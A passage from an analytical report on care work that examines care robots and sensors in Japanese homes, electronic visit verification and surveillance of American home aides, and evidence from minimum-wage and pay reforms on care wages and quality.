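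The newspaper doesn't name the surveys or give the size of their estimates, so the finding is hard to evaluate. A lack of statistical significance can mean that technology has no effect, or that a survey was too small to detect one. For example, a 5% rise in care workers' pay would probably not have been statistically significant in the 2017 data.

The council's finding on wages fits the academic studies, which give no sign that robots raised care workers' pay. Its finding on productivity conflicts with Lee and colleagues, who report that robot use was associated with higher productivity. The results may differ because the surveys measure productivity differently. If productivity means residents per worker, a home that hires more part-timers for the same number of residents becomes less productive, even if those residents get fewer pressure sores. A 28% increase in care workers would then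 lower productivity by 22%.

The council attributes the lack of a link to the fee system. Homes receive supplements for keeping certain staffing levels, and a home that reorganises around technology and cuts staff can lose them. For example, a home with 60 residents might receive ¥200 per resident per day for employing one extra worker. The supplement would bring in about ¥4.4 million a year, and the worker's average pay would be about ¥3.8 million. Even if sensors made that worker unnecessary, the home would lose about ¥600,000 a year by cutting the post.

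This explanation fits the homes' staffing levels better than the legal minimum does. Long-stay homes in the 2017 survey averaged 1.2 residents per care worker or nurse, far below the limit of three. That figure overstates their staffing, because it counts part-timers as whole workers and may include staff who work in attached services such as day care. But most homes still seem to have had room to cut posts without breaking the law, so something other than the legal minimum kept them from doing so.

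Supplements aren't the only possible explanation. The devices may save too little time to make a post unnecessary. In the ministry's trials, rounds took only two minutes less per shift. Managers may also prefer to spend the saved time on residents, which would fit the finding on restraints and pressure sores. Or homes that are short of staff may be more likely to buy technology, so a simple survey would understate its benefits, as Eggleston and colleagues argue for their own data.

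Researchers could test these explanations by matching homes' technology purchases with their fee claims. If supplements are the obstacle, staffing should fall after sensor purchases only in homes that don't claim them. If the devices save little time, staffing should not fall in either group. If managers choose better care over staff cuts, staffing should stay the same in both groups, but residents should do better.

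The council also has a financial reason to prefer an explanation that supports lower fees. 日本時事新聞's *財政審が来年度予算へ建議 高齢者医療の3割負担拡大や外来特例廃止を明記* (2026) reports that its recommendations begin from the cost of government debt, with requested interest payments at a record ¥16.6 trillion. In June, the finance minister had already presented the council's general direction in *財政制度等審議会の建議の方向* (2026), which calls for medical and elderly care to maintain quality with less labour, a reasonable aim in a country that is running out of workers.

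According to Fukushi Shimbun, the council wants the government to reduce staffing supplements and relax the conditions for receiving them, while taking care to maintain quality. In the longer term, it wants fees to reward results such as higher productivity, pay rises and improvements in residents' condition.

Relaxing the staffing conditions would let a home keep its supplement with fewer staff, so technology that saves time could also save money. This change would not by itself raise workers' pay, because the home could keep the savings. Reducing the supplements is cruder because it gives every home a reason to cut staff, even homes without sensors. Residents per worker would probably rise after such a reduction, and officials could mistake this for a gain from technology. If the government relaxed the conditions in some prefectures a year before others and left the supplements unchanged,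 researchers could compare homes with the same sensors under both rules.

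## Fieldwork and surveys: what care workers and older people report

Japanese nursing homes with robots don't seem to employ fewer people, but statistics don't capture how a robot affects an ordinary shift. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture, watching staff work before, during and after six-week trials of three robots. His book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) draws on this fieldwork, done between 2016 and 2020, and on three months with the engineers who ran a large government project to develop care robots.

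### Three robots in one nursing home

The home tried Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, the robot seal; and Pepper, a humanoid that helped with recreation. Staff rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two, even though it had seemed the most useful because over 80% of the care workers had back pain. In AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, an interview for an association of anthropologists who study ageing, Wright explains that staff wanted to care with their own hands. One worker thought Hug moved residents "like a piece of luggage".

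Residents were less opposed to the robots than staff were. Anne Allison, who reviewed the book for Pacific Affairs, notes that some residents didn't mind the robots or welcomed them, especially Paro, while staff objected that the machines interfered with the personal touch. Staff were defending both residents' dignity, as they understood it, and the part of a badly paid job that they liked.

The robots also created work. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright as saying that staff had to move the machines, clean them, start them, repeatedly explain them to residents, watch them while they ran and put them away. Suppose a robot leads a 30-minute exercise class, a worker spends ten minutes fetching it and putting it away, and someone has to stay in the room throughout. The class takes 40 minutes of staff time, ten more than if the worker had led it.

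Wright also saw the robot take over some of the talking and entertaining while staff pushed equipment around. In Autor and Thompson's terms, the robot took the harder part of the task and left staff the easier part, a kind of automation that tends to lower pay.

The home's director concluded that none of the three saved enough time, and the home didn't keep them. Staff weren't hostile to technology in general. They already wrote their records on tablets, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted. Wright found little contact between the engineers and the people who would use their machines, and Allison adds that the engineers never asked care workers for their views.

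One home's experience shows how a machine that works can still fail to save time, a problem that robot sales figures don't measure. It can't show how common the problem is.

### What has changed since Wright's fieldwork

Pepper followed scripted dialogues when the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018) described it. Current language models can hold a real conversation, so robots no longer need scripts, but staff would still have to charge, clean and move them. Bed sensors avoid much of this work because they stay in place, which may be one reason they have spread further than lifting machines.

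The trials in Wright's nursing home may also have been too short. Workers in the Resyone study took months to start liking the bed. *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain* reports that caregivers who used robots for a single day had less pain during transfers, feeding and toileting, but took longer to do all three.

Long use may even bring workers and residents closer, rather than distancing them as Wright saw. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* describes earlier findings that staff who had used transfer equipment for a long time spoke to residents more often, and that both smiled more. But a home that still uses a machine after years has probably solved the problems that made other homes give up. The same paper cites a report that about half of the Japanese facilities with robotic equipment don't seem to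 use it effectively.

A more recent example suggests that an entertainment robot can free staff if residents are safe without a worker beside them. *AI robots might be the key to caring for Japan's elderly* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025) describes a Tokyo home run by the company Zenkoukai, where a doll-sized robot sings pop songs and leads stretches while care workers do other things. Although Zenkoukai is keen on new technology, it had made only limited use of robots. In May 2026, a researcher writing in Asia Times still saw a "big gap between staged robotic demonstrations and everyday reality" in Japanese care.

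### Clocking in at the client's door

American home aides are more likely to work with an app than with a robot. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required every state to introduce electronic visit verification for Medicaid-funded personal care by January 2020. Federal inspectors had raised concerns about fraud and waste. California DHCS's *California Electronic Visit Verification* lists the six things the system must record: the type of service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the place, and the start and end times.

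In a typical visit, the aide clocks in on a phone when arriving, and the app records the time and location. Some apps require the aide to be inside a boundary around the client's home, called a geofence, to clock in or out. Afterwards, the client or the agency approves the hours. If an entry is missing or doesn't match, someone has to correct it before the aide is paid.

None of the six items records how well the aide did the job. An aide who spends 20 minutes calming a frightened client before a bath is recorded as giving the same type of service as one whose client was happy to get in. Wright calls this view of care as a series of separate tasks "algorithmic care". For *I Go Beyond and Beyond*, Ming, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 13 home health aides about work that the rest of the care team rarely notices, and found that ill-suited technology made it even less visible.

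Failures in the system can cost aides money. Upturn's *How Public Partnerships LLC Has Jeopardized Home Care Workers and Consumers* examines a New York programme in which clients choose their own aides. Many aides couldn't clock in and out reliably and lost pay, overtime or authorised hours. One client described approving an aide's hours, seeing the approval disappear, and then learning that the pay would arrive a week late. OnLabor's *Electronic visit verification surveils homecare workers and clients* mentions an Arkansas worker whose pay was $900 short, or about 52 hours of work at the American median wage for care workers.

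Correcting records also takes time. Mateescu's *Electronic Visit Verification*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on interviews with twenty workers and clients. Both groups describe burdens that nobody acknowledges. The report doesn't measure how long the corrections take, but an aide who spent ten unpaid minutes a day on the app, five days a week, would work about 43 unpaid hours a year, worth roughly $750 at the median wage.

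Clients dislike the tracking too, because an app that tracks the aide also tracks the client when they are together. OnLabor cites a 2020 survey in which clients reported leaving home less often for fear of breaking the geofence rules. *Working against the Clock* (Mateescu, 2024) adds that the check-ins create a detailed record of clients' habits. In *Views of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) among home-based personal assistance services consumers*, Gallopyn and Iezzoni (2020) hadn't planned to ask about the system, but it came up in more than half of their interviews with clients and half of those with workers. The complaints are therefore harder to dismiss as answers to a leading question.

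Visit verification can reveal a missed visit that a client with dementia may be unable to report. Virginia DMAS's *Electronic Visit Verification* lists proof of the aide's presence and fewer billing errors among the benefits. An accurate log could also protect aides. *Wage Theft and Technology in the Home Care Context* (Ming, Gong and colleagues, 2024) points out that they are especially vulnerable to employers that don't pay them in full. If an aide clocks out of one home at 10:00 and into the next at 10:40, the log shows 40 minutes that the employer may owe for travel, though the aide can use this record only with access to the data.

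Miller, Breslin and Chapman (2021), in *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*, interviewed 12 clients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas about the system's benefits and drawbacks. EVV sometimes helped particular groups, but interviewees usually thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. They reported less and worse care, technical faults, and problems with pay, recruitment and retention.

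These interviews show how a lost phone signal can lead to missing wages, but eight workers are too few to show how often this happens. Researchers could use payroll records to find out. Some states had pilots or working systems by late 2017 and others started later, so the records could be used to compare aides' pay and turnover before and after each state's start date.

Since October 2026, Virginia has also required live-in aides to use the system. Location checks do little to show when these aides are working, because they sleep in the client's house and their phones are there whether they are working or resting.

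### Scheduling software and shift apps

Software can also schedule aides' visits. Experts interviewed for a series of reports by the National Council on Aging, an American charity, expected AI to affect scheduling, records and monitoring first, according to a summary by LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers. The second report in the series, *A New Era of Care* (2026), matched AI products to 40 responsibilities of home care workers and agencies. It found very few rigorous, independent evaluations of those products.

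An aide might have five one-hour visits in a nine-hour day and spend the other four hours travelling or waiting. Software that chooses a better order might fit the visits into seven hours. The aide could go home two hours earlier, or the agency could add two visits. If the agency pays by the visit, two more would raise the aide's pay by 40% but leave less time to eat, or to stay with a client who is having a bad morning. AARP, an American organisation for older people, warns that AI in long-term care generally will reduce strain only if it doesn't "redistribute or intensify" the work.

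Shift apps go further by replacing a fixed rota with a list of open shifts that workers claim on their phones. This could suit a parent who can work only on certain days. It also lets a nursing home buy only the hours it needs, so workers may lose pay in a quiet week, and residents are cared for by more people they don't know. *The Future of Work in New Jersey*, by Rodgers and Zundl, examines care work alongside the gig economy and describes American care as a patchwork of unpaid relatives, for-profit companies and home health aides. An app fits easily into this system because many families already look for help themselves. There is much less evidence on how these apps affect aides' earnings than on visit verification, and even that evidence consists mostly of interviews.

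### Cameras as threat and as proof

For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK about cameras in private homes. The study was open to carers, nannies and cleaners, and many of the examples concern children. All the interviewees worried about cameras. Some live-in workers worried more about cameras with AI features, such as software that detects crying, because an employer could use the alerts to judge how quickly they responded.

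A bed sensor could be used in the same way. It might record that a resident got up at 2:14 and that the worker arrived at 2:21, but not that the worker was helping someone else in those seven minutes.

Other problems had more to do with employment than with AI. Contracts mentioned "CCTV" or "security systems" without explaining what the devices could detect or how long employers would keep the recordings. Some migrants felt unable to refuse a heavily monitored job because they could lose their visa or future placements. One worker found the previous worker's name still stored on a smart speaker. Complaining sometimes helped. After one complaint, an employer moved a camera out of a bedroom.

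The researchers recruited only people who had used AI devices both at work and at home, so the study can't show how common the cameras are. The researchers also didn't interview employers or inspect the devices.

*We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which American care workers discussed a system that doesn't exist yet. Six nursing assistants took part in September 2024 and 18 home aides that November. They watched a short film set in a home full of sensors. In it, the system predicts that an older man may fall and alerts his aide, who stops doing the laundry and persuades him to do a balance exercise.

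The aides expected such a system to give them more work, because they would have to learn how it worked, explain it to suspicious clients and take the blame when it failed. One aide remembered that a heated toilet with unfamiliar controls had burned a client. A nursing assistant recalled an earlier system that required answers to 50 questions for each patient.

They also saw a use for cameras. Several aides described clients who insulted, pinched or hit them, and families who refused to believe it. A recording would prove it, and a client who knew about the camera might behave better. But a family could also misread a clip, or use it to accuse an aide of neglect. In their own designs, the aides tried to keep the protection with less surveillance. One aide proposed dummy cameras that record nothing, another a mute button, and a third a sign that lights up when relatives are watching.

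The aides disagreed about monitoring. One wanted the system to send reminders to aides who neglected their duties, but two others called that kind of monitoring micromanagement. Several aides said that they weren't allowed to use the toilet in clients' homes but sometimes did, and feared that a smart toilet meant to check the client's nutrition would reveal it, which could get them fired.

### Hours and pay

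The home aides worried more about losing work than the nursing assistants did. One aide expected the system to reduce stress but also to "cut down our hours". Another asked what would disappear if the system succeeded, and answered, "The caregiver!" The nursing assistants thought their jobs were fairly safe because their patients needed so much hands-on help.

The difference makes sense because a nursing home needs someone on the floor whatever the sensors show, whereas an agency or family can cancel a visit meant mainly to check on a client. An aide with 30 paid hours a week who lost three half-hour visits would lose 5% of their income. The aides also feared that agencies would charge more for the technology, and that clients would then hire cheaper help informally. One had already lost a job with a couple when another aide offered to do it for less.

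All 18 aides were Pacific Islanders who spoke Tongan and English, and many had entered care work through family and community. Their fears help identify what a trial should measure, such as paid hours per aide before and after the sensors are installed, but they should not be read as a forecast.

Expectations about pay are even less certain. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people in early 2024, including eight healthcare workers, all of them doctors. Two of the doctors expected AI to leave their pay unchanged because they would still be responsible for patients. Three thought hospitals would cut salaries to pay for the AI, and two expected to lose income because fewer patients would come.

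Care workers have less bargaining power than doctors, but the legal minimum wage limits how far pay could fall for many of them. The restaurant staff in the same study may be a closer comparison. Five of the eight expected no pay cut, because labour law protected their pay and much of their income came from tips. These interviews cannot establish how AI affects wages, because people were guessing about machines that most of them had never used.

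### What workers want and what older people accept

In September 2026, a research institute at Kyung Hee University in South Korea asked 104 people aged 65 and over, living in the community, what they wanted from AI that can act physically. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that emergencies and safety came first. Among specific uses, 32.7% chose safety checks while they used the bathroom or bathed. Help getting to the bathroom at night and responses to memory problems, such as leaving the gas on, each got 30.8%. The gap between 32.7% and 30.8% is two respondents, so the order means little.

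The institute also surveyed 115 nursing home workers in August and September. They most wanted help with moving people, which they rated as their heaviest burden at 72.3 points out of 100. The most popular specific function for a machine, chosen by 39.1%, was walking with residents and supporting them so that they don't fall.

Both groups wanted to prevent falls, but they differed on robots touching people. Among the older people, 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies, which a robot must do to move someone from bed to wheelchair. In the same group, 41.3% thought a robot would be hard to use, and 29.8% feared that fewer people would visit them.

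The two groups were also thinking of different people. Someone who still lives in the community may imagine a robot washing them when they can still wash themselves. A nursing home worker is thinking of a resident who can't stand and has to be washed by either a machine or a tired worker. The institute would have to survey residents of the same nursing homes to find out whether they disagree with the workers. The survey also measured demand, not use, and the institute presented it at a forum meant to promote the industry.

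*Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* gives a more detailed list of tasks to hand over, drawn from interviews with nursing assistants. They wanted machines to check the expiry dates of snacks in residents' wardrobes, sort medicines for the right person and time, and lead repetitive leg and ankle exercises. One said that skilled work was manageable, but that staff sometimes couldn't keep up with the physical demands. Machines could do most of these tasks without replacing a conversation, much like the vacuuming in Wright's nursing home.

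Relatives and managers tend to be more favourable than care workers or older people. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* summarises earlier studies in East Asia, Europe and the United States in which family caregivers generally welcomed help from robots, partly for the break it would give them. In the Japanese ministry's trials, senior staff were more positive about morale than ordinary workers. Relatives and managers often choose the equipment, so a home could buy a machine that both the worker and the resident dislike.

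### Dignity, loneliness and being watched

Older people and their advocates object that a machine may treat a person as a thing. The worker who compared Hug's passengers to luggage was making this objection, and a robot that washed someone who was asking it to stop would be worse. One answer is that human help can also be humiliating, and some people would rather have a machine wipe them than a stranger or their own son.

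The National Council on Aging quotes Karen Herman, who runs an organisation for people with intellectual disabilities, as saying that a robot "can feel more neutral" to her clients, who spend much of their lives among authority figures. A person who steers a robot arm to eat also decides when the next mouthful comes, which a hurried human helper may not allow. Someone with advanced dementia, however, may not even understand what is touching them.

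Loneliness is a harder objection to answer. Jason Danely, who interviewed Wright for AAGE, studies people caring for relatives in Japan. He found that these carers talked about touch and closeness and never mentioned robots. But in the article that the World Economic Forum published, an 84-year-old woman who had just exercised with Pepper said she thought robots could be conversation partners for the many people who live alone.

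A talking robot can provide company on an evening that someone would have spent in silence, but the person ends up with less company if a council uses the robot to justify fewer visits. For a client who gets seven half-hour visits a week, losing two means an hour less with another person. The Koreans who feared that fewer people would come were objecting to such cuts, and better conversation software wouldn't reassure them. A survey could separate the two cases by asking people whether they would want the robot if their visits stayed the same, and whether they would want it if they lost one.

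Clients in American homes already object to being watched. One asked an aide who took part in Green and colleagues' workshops, "what are you recording?" The usual argument for monitoring is that it lets people stay at home longer and with less interference. One aide argued that a camera would let her leave the room and give a client more independence. A bed sensor can do the same at night and records much less than a camera.

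But monitoring tends to go beyond the danger that justified it. The aides who wanted to switch cameras off for themselves also proposed a body camera, an ankle monitor and a leash for clients. One thought it was good that the system would catch a woman with diabetes secretly eating chocolate. The woman might reasonably prefer to do that privately in her own home.

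## Pay reforms as natural experiments: what has raised care wages

The American home aides feared that sensors would cost them hours and income, but few studies of technology measure either. Researchers studying Japanese nursing homes could not tell whether robots raised or lowered care workers' pay. Pay laws have much clearer effects. In April 2016, the British government raised the minimum wage for workers aged 25 and over from £6.70 an hour to £7.20. About half the staff in the average English care home had been earning less than the new minimum.

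Reforms like this one provide a benchmark for technology's effect on wages. They show how far wages move when the law or the funding changes, and how employers find the money. The evidence is also easier to trust than evidence on technology, because managers choose whether to buy sensors but don't set the minimum wage. Economists can therefore treat a change in the minimum as a natural experiment and compare homes that had to raise pay a lot with homes that hardly had to.

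### Minimum wages in American nursing homes

Ruffini compared nursing homes in neighbouring counties over 25 years of minimum wage increases. Homes a few miles apart face similar local conditions, so if a gap opens between them after the minimum wage rises in only one county, the increase is probably the cause.

A 10% higher minimum wage raised nursing assistants' earnings by only 1.2% to 2.0%, because many of them already earned more than the new minimum. At about $13 an hour, that is 16 to 26 cents more. Nursing homes didn't employ significantly fewer assistants. Fewer workers seem to have left, and more new recruits stayed for at least three months. Workplace injuries and illnesses fell by about 2.5%, although the fall in serious ones was not statistically significant.

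| Outcome for residents | Effect of a 10% higher minimum wage |
|---|---|
| Violations found by inspectors | 1% to 2% fewer |
| Moderate or severe pressure sores | 1.7% fewer |
| Deaths in nursing homes | 3.1% to 3.3% fewer |
| Urinary infections | No significant change |
| Sedating and other psychotropic drugs | No reduction, possibly more |
| Chance of at least one severe violation | Higher |

The fall in deaths would amount to at least 15,000 a year across the country, a surprisingly large effect for a pay increase of a few cents an hour. Some checks support this estimate, since deaths didn't rise in hospitals or elsewhere, and neighbouring counties had similar trends before the increases. Homes took in somewhat different residents afterwards, but this explains at most 22% of the fall. However, deaths rose slightly in one version of the analysis, which covered all counties and allowed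 each state its own trend. The evidence that care improved is stronger than the evidence that deaths would fall by 15,000 a year.

Residents who paid for themselves bore most of the cost, and owners' profits didn't change significantly. About three quarters of the extra income per resident came from higher private prices. The rest came from admitting more private residents and fewer on Medicaid. According to McKnight's, a trade publication covering the study's final version, private residents paid about $5.90 more a day, or $2,150 a year. Homes also had 0.3 fewer Medicaid residents per 100 beds. That change is small for any one home, but with 1.4 million nursing home residents nationally, it would mean roughly 4,000 fewer places for people on low incomes.

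### Minimum wages in English care homes

English homes had much less freedom to raise prices. Councils paid for about 60% of residential places in 2014, and they cut the fees they paid by an average of 5% in real terms between 2010 and 2016. *Changing the Structure of Minimum Wages* (Giupponi and Machin, 2018) followed 4,134 homes for a year after the 2016 minimum wage increase. Average pay rose about 5% more in homes where everyone had earned less than the new £7.20 rate than in homes where nobody had. Workers under 25 also got rises, although the new rate didn't cover them.

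The hardest-hit homes were no more likely to close, and the economists found little sign of job losses. These homes did not look after more residents per hour of work, and their ratings from the care regulator got worse. Among 931 homes that inspectors rated both before and after the increase, a 4% rise in average pay lowered the overall rating by about 0.1 on a four-step scale, equivalent to one home in ten dropping a grade. Homes inspected twice in so short a time had poorer ratings to begin with. Giupponi and Machin adjusted for this, but the result may not apply to better homes.

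Higher wages improved care in American homes but worsened it in English ones. Ruffini suggests that prices explain the difference, since American homes could charge private residents more, while English homes had to save money elsewhere. This seems the most likely explanation, though the two countries also inspect homes differently, and the English study covers only one wage increase.

Hours may have fallen too. Vadean and Allan (2020), in *The Effects of Minimum Wage Policy on the Long-Term Care Sector*, measured changes from April 2015 to October 2016, when two increases raised the minimum wage by more than 10% in total. In care homes where every care worker had earned less than the new minimum, hourly pay rose about 6% more than in homes where none had, and total weekly hours fell about 6% more. These changes nearly cancel out, so workers in the most affected homes may have earned no more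 as a group than they would have without the reform. The share of care workers on zero-hours contracts also rose by about one percentage point more in these homes, at least in the short term.

Giupponi and Machin found no significant fall in hours. But their comparison starts in March 2016, eight months after the government announced the increase, so it would have missed any hours that homes cut before then. Vadean and Allan's result on hours is more convincing because their comparison starts earlier.

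The reform also made experienced care workers more likely to earn the same as new ones. In care homes, the share of care workers aged 25 and over who earned the legal minimum or less rose from about 35% to 49%.

When Britain introduced a national minimum wage in 1999, care home owners seem to have paid part of the cost. Machin and Wilson (2004), in *Minimum wages in a low-wage labour market*, found large pay rises, some job losses and no effect on closures. Later studies reviewed by Vadean and Allan found that care homes spent less on supervisors and made lower profits. Giupponi and Machin had no profit data for 2016, so owners may have paid part of the cost then too.

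### Public money with conditions

Governments can avoid this squeeze by raising the fee along with the wage, but a home that gets a higher fee doesn't have to spend it on staff. Almost half of American states had therefore introduced a wage pass-through by 2010, according to Baughman and Smith's *The effect of Medicaid wage pass-through programs on the wages* (2010). Under a pass-through, Medicaid pays homes more on condition that the extra money goes to direct care staff. Heely (2026) explains in *Assessing the Impact of Connecticut Medicaid Wage Pass-Through Policies* that homes must show that they used the money to raise staff compensation.

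Pass-throughs can also lead homes to employ more people. *Staffing subsidies and the quality of care in nursing homes* (Foster and Lee, 2015) found that they increased staffing by about 1% on average, and by 2.7% in homes with few Medicaid residents. Cases of worsening pressure sores fell by 0.9%. The gains were small, but the state paid for them, so homes didn't need to cut hours or charge private residents more.

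Illinois tried a stronger incentive in 2022 by linking payment to staffing levels. A home that provided 70% of the staff hours its residents needed received an extra $9 a day for each Medicaid resident. The bonus rose with staffing to a maximum of $38.68, on top of a basic rate that averaged $181.78. *Alleviating Worker Shortages Through Targeted Subsidies* (Gandhi, Olenski and colleagues, 2024) uses payroll records to compare Illinois homes with homes in other states.

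The typical Illinois home added 106 hours of staff time a week, the equivalent of two to three full-time workers. Homes mostly hired new nursing assistants, who cost less than nurses, and relied slightly more on part-time and contract workers. A later study by Olenski and others linked the policy to modestly better health among residents (HealthDay, *Policy incentivizing high staffing of nursing homes may improve patient health*, 2026). The bonus rewarded hours worked rather than hourly pay, so it is better evidence on easing a shortage than on raising wages.

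Each dollar of bonus produced 86 cents' worth of additional staffing in homes with many Medicaid residents, but 4 cents' worth in homes with few, because most of those already had enough staff to collect the bonus without hiring. Gandhi and colleagues found that an earlier Illinois reform, which simply raised the Medicaid rate in 2019, had no short-term effect on staffing. A higher rate may be necessary for better pay or staffing, but homes may not spend it on either unless the rules require it.

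### Settlements for a whole sector

Some governments and tribunals have set pay for all care workers at once.

| Country | Reform | Size | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Tribunal raised minimum pay rates in aged care, 2023 to 2025 | Up to 28.5% | Mainly the federal government |
| New Zealand | Pay-equity settlement, 2017 | Roughly 15% to 50% | The government, NZ$2 billion over five years |
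| England | Fair Pay Agreement, due by April 2028 | About 20p an hour from the money promised | The government; any larger rise has no agreed source |
| Japan | Pay supplements, raised in 2026 | Up to ¥17,000 a month | Care insurance, through premiums, taxes and users' charges |
| United States | Rule on the wage share of Medicaid home care payments, due in 2030 | Depends on what each agency spends on pay now | Agencies, from their other spending |

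Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal that sets minimum pay for each industry, concluded that employers had undervalued care work because women did most of it. It raised aged-care rates by 15% in June 2023 and by further amounts in 2025. The federal government committed A$11.3 billion over four years to fund the first increase, so homes didn't have to. A 28.5% rise would add £3.59 to an English care worker's £12.60 an hour.

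New Zealand's settlement followed a court case by Kristine Bartlett, a care worker who argued that care work would pay more if mostly men did it. The settlement raised pay for about 55,000 workers. Pay for those on the legal minimum rose from NZ$15.75 an hour to at least NZ$19 in July 2017, an increase of 21%. But the settlement covered only five years, and care workers' unions later filed a new claim. In May 2025, Parliament made such claims harder to bring and cancelled 33 in progress, including the care workers' claim. A pay rise from a temporary settlement can lose its value as other wages rise, even if nobody reverses it.

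New Zealand also passed a law in 2022 that let unions and employers negotiate minimum terms for a whole sector. The next government repealed it before any sector had completed an agreement. The Resolution Foundation says coordinating employers was a key barrier there, and expects a similar problem in England, where the sector contains a wide range of organisations. Workers may also be hard to represent, since only 18% of those in UK social care belong to a union.

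England's Fair Pay Agreement will nevertheless use much the same method. A new body will have equal numbers of union and employer representatives and an independent chair, as the Royal College of Nursing's *Adult social care Fair Pay Agreement* (2026) explains. The terms they agree will become part of every covered worker's contract. The health secretary will set the limits of the negotiations. In November 2026, ministers published draft regulations to create the body, then appointed Christina McAnea to chair it. Talks begin in April 2027, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New Chair to lead landmark care worker pay talks* (2026), and the first settlement should follow by April 2028.

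The government has promised £500 million, which could come to about 20p an hour if shared equally among 1.5 million workers, according to a Health Foundation estimate in Healthcare Management's *Government unveils £500m Fair Pay Agreement for care workers*. The legal minimum wage rose by 50p an hour in April 2026. When the government announced the money, the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, pointed out that a recent increase in employers' national insurance, a payroll tax, would cost the sector more than £500 million in a single year.

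In 2026, Japan increased the supplements that care employers must spend on wages, outside the usual three-year cycle of fee revisions, but care workers' pay still seems to be falling further behind other workers' pay. *基本報酬の増額求める 介護17団体が要望書* (2026), a report in the welfare newspaper 福祉新聞, describes a September survey of 8,219 care providers in which pay had risen by 3.93% on average. Regular employees across all industries had gained 5.01% in that year's spring wage negotiations. If that difference applied to all care workers, their pay would fall from 71.4% of the all-industry average to 70.7%.

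The survey also found that 56% of providers were making a loss, though the 17 trade and professional bodies behind it have an interest in reporting hardship. On 6 October they asked the government to raise basic fees in the 2027 revision and to adjust them for inflation every year. Their request conflicts with the advice of the finance ministry's council, which wants to reduce some of the supplements that homes receive.

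Since 2015, agencies have had to pay American home aides the federal minimum wage and overtime, but in July 2025 the Labor Department proposed removing both protections. For an aide who works 50 hours a week at the median wage of $17.36, the overtime premium adds about $87 a week. An agency can avoid that cost by limiting the aide to 40 hours, and the aide then loses $174 a week in ordinary pay. How much the overtime rule helps aides therefore depends on whether agencies have enough staff to limit hours.

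The other rule, from 2024, requires agencies to spend at least 80% of Medicaid payments for most home care on aides' pay and benefits, starting in 2030. If an agency receives $30 an hour and now spends $21 of it on its aides, it would have to spend $24, a 14% increase. The state would pay nothing extra, so the agency would have to cut its profit or its spending on administration or training.

### Higher pay without more funding

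Most of the evidence contradicts the common objection from employers and councils that raising pay without extra funding will reduce the number of jobs. Neither Ruffini nor Giupponi and Machin found clear losses, and the British increases of 1999 and 2016 didn't cause homes to close, although the first did lead to some job losses. Their case is stronger on hours and quality, because both seem to have suffered in England in 2016, when councils held fees down.

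That makes the size of the settlement a problem for England. If £500 million pays for 20p an hour, a rise of £1 would cost about £2.5 billion a year, and someone other than the government would have to find £2 billion of it. In Giupponi and Machin's survey, staff accounted for about 60% of a care home's costs, so a £1 rise on £12.60, or 8%, would raise total costs by nearly 5%. A home with private residents could charge them more, as American homes did, but one that relies on the council would need the council to raise its fees.

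Councils won't have a seat on the negotiating body (Ford, 2026, *LGA warns councils 'sidelined' by social care Fair Pay Agreement*). Their association has warned that the funding probably won't cover the full cost and that an agreement could endanger the supply of care (Eichler, 2026, *Burnham unveils plans to reform social care workforce*). The association is asking for money, but its warning is consistent with what happened in 2016. The government says adult social care will have over £4.6 billion more funding in 2028–29 than in 2025–26. This could pay for a larger settlement if councils don't need it to support a growing number of clients.

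Lower turnover could repay part of the cost of a £1-an-hour pay rise, but probably not all of it. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity that studies poverty, estimates that each care worker vacancy costs an employer £9,282 in lost output while it recruits and trains a replacement. Paying 20 full-time workers £1 an hour more would cost a home about £41,600 a year, so four or five fewer of them would have to leave each year to cover it. At England's care worker turnover of 34.3%, about seven of the 20 leave each year, so turnover would have to fall to about 12%. Even employers that combine good pay with secure hours and training have turnover of 15.3%.

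### Whether higher wages bring in technology

Higher wages should make machines more attractive, because each hour that a device saves is worth more, but the effect on any single purchase is modest. If American wages rose by 10%, the Stretch 4 robot would have to save 52 minutes of paid care a day to cover its price, down from 57. That would change the decision to buy a device that nearly pays for itself, but not one that saves only ten minutes a day.

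Studies of minimum wage increases found little sign that care homes responded by automating. Ruffini found no shift towards other inputs or more skilled staff, and Giupponi and Machin found no increase in residents per hour worked. But neither study counted devices, and the data in both end in 2017, when less automation technology was available. They can't rule out that higher wages would lead homes to buy more bed sensors or note-taking software today.

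Homes may also save labour in ways that harm residents. Allan, Vadean and Nizalova (2025) cite a 2006 study by Cawley and colleagues as evidence that American nursing homes replaced some labour with other inputs when wages rose. According to Ruffini, the study found that homes with higher minimum wages used fewer physical restraints and more psychotropic drugs. Sedated residents need less supervision, and the drugs cost much less than sensors. Ruffini's own estimates also point towards more use of these drugs, though less clearly. Officials who hope that higher wages will encourage automation should check prescriptions as well as equipment purchases.

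A pay rise without a higher fee also leaves a home with less money to invest. A Japanese provider already making a loss may have a stronger reason to buy a lifting bed after wages rise, but no way to pay for it. The American 80% rule could have a similar effect, because an agency that receives $30 an hour would have to buy devices out of the $6 not reserved for staff.

On the other hand, a wage-share rule would guarantee workers part of any gain from technology if Medicaid paid a fixed amount per visit. Suppose it paid $30, and better equipment shortened the visit from 60 minutes to 50. The agency would still have to spend $24 on staff, so the aide's compensation would rise from $24 an hour to $28.80. If Medicaid paid by the hour, the payment would shrink with the visit and the aide would gain nothing per hour.

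Japan has come closest to tying technology funding to pay. Its 2026 fee revision funded a rise of about ¥10,000 a month for care staff generally, plus ¥7,000 for care workers whose employers were working to raise productivity or cooperating with other providers. Few other care systems offer workers higher pay when their employer adopts new methods.

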